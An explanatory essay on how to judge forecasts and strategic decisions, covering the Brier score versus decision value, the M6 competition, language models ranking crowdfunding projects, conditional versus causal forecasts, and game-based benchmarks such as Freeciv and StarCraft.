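Decisions need baselines as much as forecasts do. One baseline is keeping the current policy, which corresponds to the no-change forecast and is hard to beat where people have spent years adjusting the policy. Another is choosing at random, which is usually easier to beat. A third is spreading resources equally, which requires no forecasts. A fourth is following a simple rule, such as funding the cheapest proposal that meets the requirements, which uses a little information but no judgment about the particular case.

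Usually nobody sees how the baseline would have done. If a company abandons its old pricing, nobody learns what it would have sold at the old prices. Small investments are an exception because they barely move prices, so anyone can calculate afterwards what splitting the money equally would have earned. But for the same reason, investing small sums tests only part of strategic judgment.

### A better Brier score can be worth less

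Suppose a fruit grower can protect her crop from frost for $1,000 a night. If frost comes and she hasn't protected the crop, she loses $10,000. Protection is worthwhile when the chance of frost is above 1,000/10,000, or 10%. Over 100 nights, two calibrated forecasters sort the nights differently:

| Nights | Nights with frost | Ann's forecast | Ben's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 7.5% | 0% |
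| 40 | 6 | 7.5% | 15% |
| 10 | 4 | 40% | 70% |
| 10 | 10 | 100% | 70% |
| **Brier score** | | **0.080** | **0.093** |
| **Grower's total cost** | | **$80,000** | **$60,000** |

Ann has the better Brier score because she can tell certain frosts from likely ones. That doesn't help the grower, who protects her crop in both cases. The grower needs to know which nights have a frost risk above 10%, and Ann forecasts 7.5% both for nights with no risk and for nights with a 15% risk. Protecting every night would cost $100,000, and never protecting would cost $200,000. Compared with protecting every night, Ann's forecasts save the grower $20,000 and Ben's save her $40,000.

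If protection cost $6,000 a night, the threshold would be 60% and the order would reverse. Following Ann would cost $160,000 and following Ben $180,000. The better fixed rule, never protecting, would cost $200,000.

The Brier score averages over all such thresholds. Suppose a grower loses 1 if frost hits unprotected crops and pays c to protect them, so her threshold is c, and the forecast probability of frost is p. If frost comes, each grower with a threshold above p has left her crops unprotected and lost 1 − c more than necessary. If it doesn't, each grower with a threshold below p has wasted c. With thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average avoidable cost is (1 − p)²/2 in the first case and p²/2 in the second, which is half the Brier score. The Brier score is therefore a sensible summary when nobody knows who will use the forecasts, but it can mislead someone who knows her own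 costs.

### The M6 competition

Investing allows a test on real decisions, although share prices barely react to a small investor. *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) reports a year-long contest that scored both forecasts and investments. The contest covered 50 US stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of assets that trade like shares. Every four weeks from March 2022, teams gave the probability that each one's return would fall in the lowest fifth of the 100, the next fifth, and so on. They also submitted a portfolio, which could include bets on falling prices. Each portfolio's score was its total return divided by the standard deviation of its daily returns.

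The forecasting baseline gave each fifth a 20% chance, and the investment baseline put equal amounts into all 100 assets. Of the 163 teams that competed from the start, 38 beat the first baseline, 47 beat the second and 11 beat both. If forecasting and investing were unrelated, about 11 teams (38 × 47/163) would have beaten both. Among the 138 teams that submitted their own forecasts, the correlation between the two scores was 0.04.

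The equal split returned only 0.5% over the year, but the teams that submitted their own portfolios lost 3.1% on average. Some teams had lost interest, since 39 of the 163 never updated their first submission.

M6 doesn't show that accurate forecasts are useless to investors. None of the 11 teams beat the forecasting baseline by more than 2.2%, so they had little insight to exploit. A year is also too short to measure investment skill. Over about 240 trading days, the score of a portfolio with no advantage varies around zero by luck alone, with a standard deviation of about 15. The teams' scores had a standard deviation of 9.8, so luck could account for all the differences between them and hide a real link between forecast accuracy and investment performance.

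Many teams may not have used their forecasts to invest, either. The 15 best investors put no more money into the assets they had forecast accurately than into the others. The same was true of the 15 best investors among the teams that had said they would base their investments on their forecasts.

### Ranking ventures before the results are known

Language models clearly outperformed people in a test of choosing between ventures. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) used 30 US technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in late 2025. They gave 19 models a summary of about 500 words for each project, with names and funding totals removed. Each model compared every pair of projects twice, in both orders, and predicted which would raise more. A crowd of 346 managers collectively made the same comparisons, and three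 investors with business-school training ranked all 30 projects on camera, without AI or search engines.

Csaszar and colleagues didn't test a simple rule, but one is easy to add using their list of projects. The rule in the table ranks every physical product above every app, website and software project, in random order within each group. The last column shows how much money a forecaster's top five picks raised, as a share of what the actual top five raised.

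| Forecaster | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order | Share of top-five money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 | 79% | Over 83% |
| Physical products first | 0.54 | 69% | 42% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Crowd of managers | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Random order | 0 | 50% | 19% |

The average model had a correlation of 0.51, so the rule would typically have done slightly better than both the average model and the best investor. Much of the models' apparent foresight could therefore come from knowing that gadgets raise more than apps. The comparison favors the rule, however, because the rule was chosen after looking at the results. Someone who knew crowdfunding well might have proposed it beforehand, but how well it works on other projects is unknown.

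The last column is better evidence that the best models used information that the rule didn't. But two products, a vacuum cleaner and a ring for controlling a computer, accounted for 78% of the money raised by the top five projects, so that column mostly shows who picked those two. Someone choosing five of the 13 physical products at random would pick both 13% of the time. The crowd picked both despite ranking the other projects badly, so its ranking, like the grower's frost forecasts, was most accurate where the most money was at stake.

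The gap between the best model and the best investor could also be luck (p = 0.063), especially since Gemini was the best of 19 models. Csaszar and colleagues retested the models, but not people, on 26 other projects. The models' correlations were slightly lower, and their rankings in the two tests had a correlation of 0.54.

This was a forecast of how customers would behave, and the ranking couldn't affect the money raised. Csaszar and colleagues acknowledge that many strategic decisions also depend on how competitors react and on how well the decision-maker carries out the plan. Someone buying a company, for example, has to predict how well she will run it.

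### Predicting how others will respond

Ordinary forecasting questions test one part of strategic judgment, the ability to predict what other people will do. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) looked for mistakes in such predictions in a backtest of 1,417 questions from late 2025. The agent they examined ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and could search only a saved collection of web pages. Expert human forecasters reviewed 130 of its weakest forecasts and found significant strategic errors in 24. It most often misjudged leaders' incentives, whether leaders would do what they had said, and how institutions work.

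In one case, the agent gave a 72% chance that Nigeria's university lecturers would hold a nationwide strike of at least a week. It relied on a statement by their union's president that the next phase "will be total and there will be no going back". The union was bargaining, and it soon suspended a shorter warning strike. In December it signed an agreement that included a 40% pay rise. A more accurate system that Liptay and colleagues built gave the strike a 30% chance, partly because the two sides had already made progress on five of the union's seven demands.

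The 24 errors don't give an overall error rate, because the reviewers saw only forecasts that had gone badly. The agent may have made the same mistakes elsewhere and still been right by luck. Even a forecaster who predicted the union's behavior perfectly would not necessarily know what the government should offer it.

### Conditional and causal forecasts

To advise the government, a forecaster would have to predict what each offer would lead to. A conditional forecast, written P(Y | X), is the probability of Y in the cases where X happens. A causal forecast, written P(Y | do(X)), is the probability of Y if someone brings X about. For example, rain is more likely when people are carrying umbrellas, but handing out umbrellas doesn't change the chance of rain.

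FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* shows how badly a conditional forecast can mislead about a policy's effect. The company asked Claude Opus 5 about a US law pausing the training of the most advanced AI models before the end of 2026. The model gave a 62% chance of an AI-caused event doing over $1 billion in damage if the law passed, and 8% if it didn't. It gave the law only a 1.5% chance of passing, and reasoned that Congress would act so quickly only after a severe shock. A policymaker who saw only the 62% and 8% figures might wrongly conclude that a pause makes disaster about eight times as likely.

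Numbers like these can arise even if a pause has no effect. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a major AI accident:

| | Chance of a pause | Chance of over $1 billion in damage |
|---|---|---|
| After an accident | 50% | 90% |
| Without an accident | 0.5% | 7% |

Suppose a pause has a 1.5% chance overall. Because most pauses follow accidents, the chance of damage is 63% given a pause and 8% given none. If pausing cut the risk by a quarter in every case, the chance of damage given a pause would still be 47%, so comparing it with the 8% would make a useful policy look dangerous.

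One remedy is to compare cases in which the common cause is the same. In the table, the chance of damage after an accident is 90% with or without a pause. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that AI could do this with many causes at once. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human forecaster but only modestly expensive for an AI system. This method works only if the forecaster has included the right factors. It also goes wrong if she holds constant something the decision would change, because that hides part of the decision's effect. Alexander knows of at least one company trying something similar, but knows of no studies of how well it works.

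FutureSearch sells a simpler approach. It prompts a model to imagine advising someone who is about to make a decision, and to forecast the outcome of each option, including other people's reactions. The company says this works when a single decision-maker supplies the background, decides soon and can't easily reverse the decision. That describes a grant-maker but not Congress, so the method doesn't solve the problem in the pause example. The company's evidence is that the model's reasoning resembles a good human adviser's and that its forecaster does well on ordinary questions, but neither shows that it estimates the effect of a grant correctly.

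Even plain conditional questions have been difficult for AI. According to Alexander's November 2026 article, the institute found about a year earlier that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully grasp the concept. He gives no scores, and newer models may do better. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and hoped to have better measurements within months.

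Conditional forecasts are also hard to score, because testers have to discard them when the condition doesn't occur. If each condition has a 1.5% chance, 100 forecasts will yield one or two usable results on average. ForecastBench (2025) describes a way to avoid this by asking about pairs of events. The model gives the probabilities that both events happen, only the first happens, only the second happens, and neither happens. Testers can always score these four forecasts, and they can calculate the conditional forecast by dividing the probability of both events by the probability of the condition.

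Small inconsistencies can then change a conditional forecast a great deal. If a model assigns a 0.9% chance to a pause followed by damage and a 1.5% chance to a pause, the implied chance of damage given a pause is 60%. If it assigns the pause a 2% chance when asked separately, the implied chance falls to 45%.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures such inconsistencies by calculating how much a gambler could win from a model with no risk. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that a share price will rise, a 30% chance that it will rise on high trading volume, and a 30% chance that it will rise on low volume. The last two should add up to 50%. If the model trades contracts that pay $1 at prices matching its probabilities, a gambler can buy the first contract from it for 50 cents and sell it the other two for 30 cents each, for a certain profit of 10 cents. Andrews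 and Sarkar found substantial inconsistency in forecasts about stock returns, and irrelevant details in the question could make it ten times worse. The test doesn't require knowing outcomes, so it could also check forecasts about options that nobody chooses, although consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

### Replaying a game with one change

Real decisions can't be rerun to see how another option would have turned out, but in a computer game a tester can load a saved position, change one thing and see what happens. The institute is using Freeciv, a free strategy game in which rival civilizations build cities, develop technology and fight. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), published in June, reports the first results. Forecasters read a report on the game at turn 60 and predict its state at later points, up to turn 270.

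For the causal questions, Lee and colleagues either switched one civilization's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury, then let the game continue. All nine models they compared forecast the altered games better when they knew about the change, with average improvements ranging from 0.013 to 0.062.

A control test makes this harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on the ordinary question and 0.165 when the question included a condition that changed nothing. With the real change of government, its score worsened to 0.360. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the model reacted to the change itself and not just to the word "if". But answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so even if the model did react to the change, it predicted the effect badly.

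The models weren't impressive on ordinary Freeciv questions either. Their average Brier scores ranged from 0.220 to 0.313, so some did worse than answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25. The average across the nine models worsened from 0.205 for questions 30 turns ahead to 0.264 for questions 210 turns ahead. In a pilot with ten people and 24 numerical questions, the group's average forecast had an error of 0.154, slightly worse than the 0.152 from spreading the probability equally over the possible ranges. Lee and colleagues treat the pilot only as a check that people can do the task.

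These tests are a demonstration, and they don't yet include conditional questions based on changes that arise naturally during games, which are needed to measure how far a model confuses conditional forecasts with causal ones. Chance events can also make two versions of a game diverge for reasons unrelated to the change being tested. Lee and colleagues propose replaying each version many times, which would solve this.

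The opponents in these games follow fixed rules, and Lee and colleagues warn that skill at predicting them may not carry over to opponents who adapt as people do. Alexander suggests that the gap between ordinary and causal forecasting may be similar in Freeciv and in the real world, even though the real world is harder to forecast, but nobody has tested this.

### What a win rate shows

Games can also test an AI system's choices directly. The rules and the goal are clear, and a system can play hundreds of games, so luck matters less than in a single real decision. Csaszar and colleagues cite a study by Allen and McDonald in which language models outperformed people in a business simulation. But the designers of a simulation have already defined its payoffs, whereas a real company often has to work out what its goals should be.

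A win rate also depends heavily on the opponents. Suppose a player wins 90% of games against weak opponents and 7% against strong ones. It would win 71% of its games against ten weak opponents and three strong ones, but only 26% against three weak and ten strong.

*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gives language models one hour to write a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, then tests the program against 13 fixed opponents. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score of the nine models, but its programs won only 7% of their games against the three strongest programs written by people. Because the opponents stay the same, scores for different generations of models are comparable. An earlier version of the test rated models partly by their games against each other, so a model's rating depended on which others had entered.

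The models start with the source code of three simple demonstration programs, which are also among the opponents. Submitting one of these unchanged would be a natural baseline, much like copying the market price on ForecastBench. A model's results also vary between attempts. The best and worst of Gemini 4 Argon's five programs were 18 points apart, while the models in third and fifth place were separated by less than 2 points.

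StarSkirmish mainly tests programming. The models make no decisions during the scored games, and their scores correlate with their results on a test of olympiad programming problems. Preparation involves some strategy, since the models have to decide how to spend the hour they are given. Those that practised more against the seven strongest opponents generally scored higher, although Claude Fable 5.1 did fairly well while practising almost entirely against weaker ones. But the models practised against the same programs that later determined their scores, so a winning program may exploit weaknesses in those particular opponents and could lose to one that changes its tactics in response.
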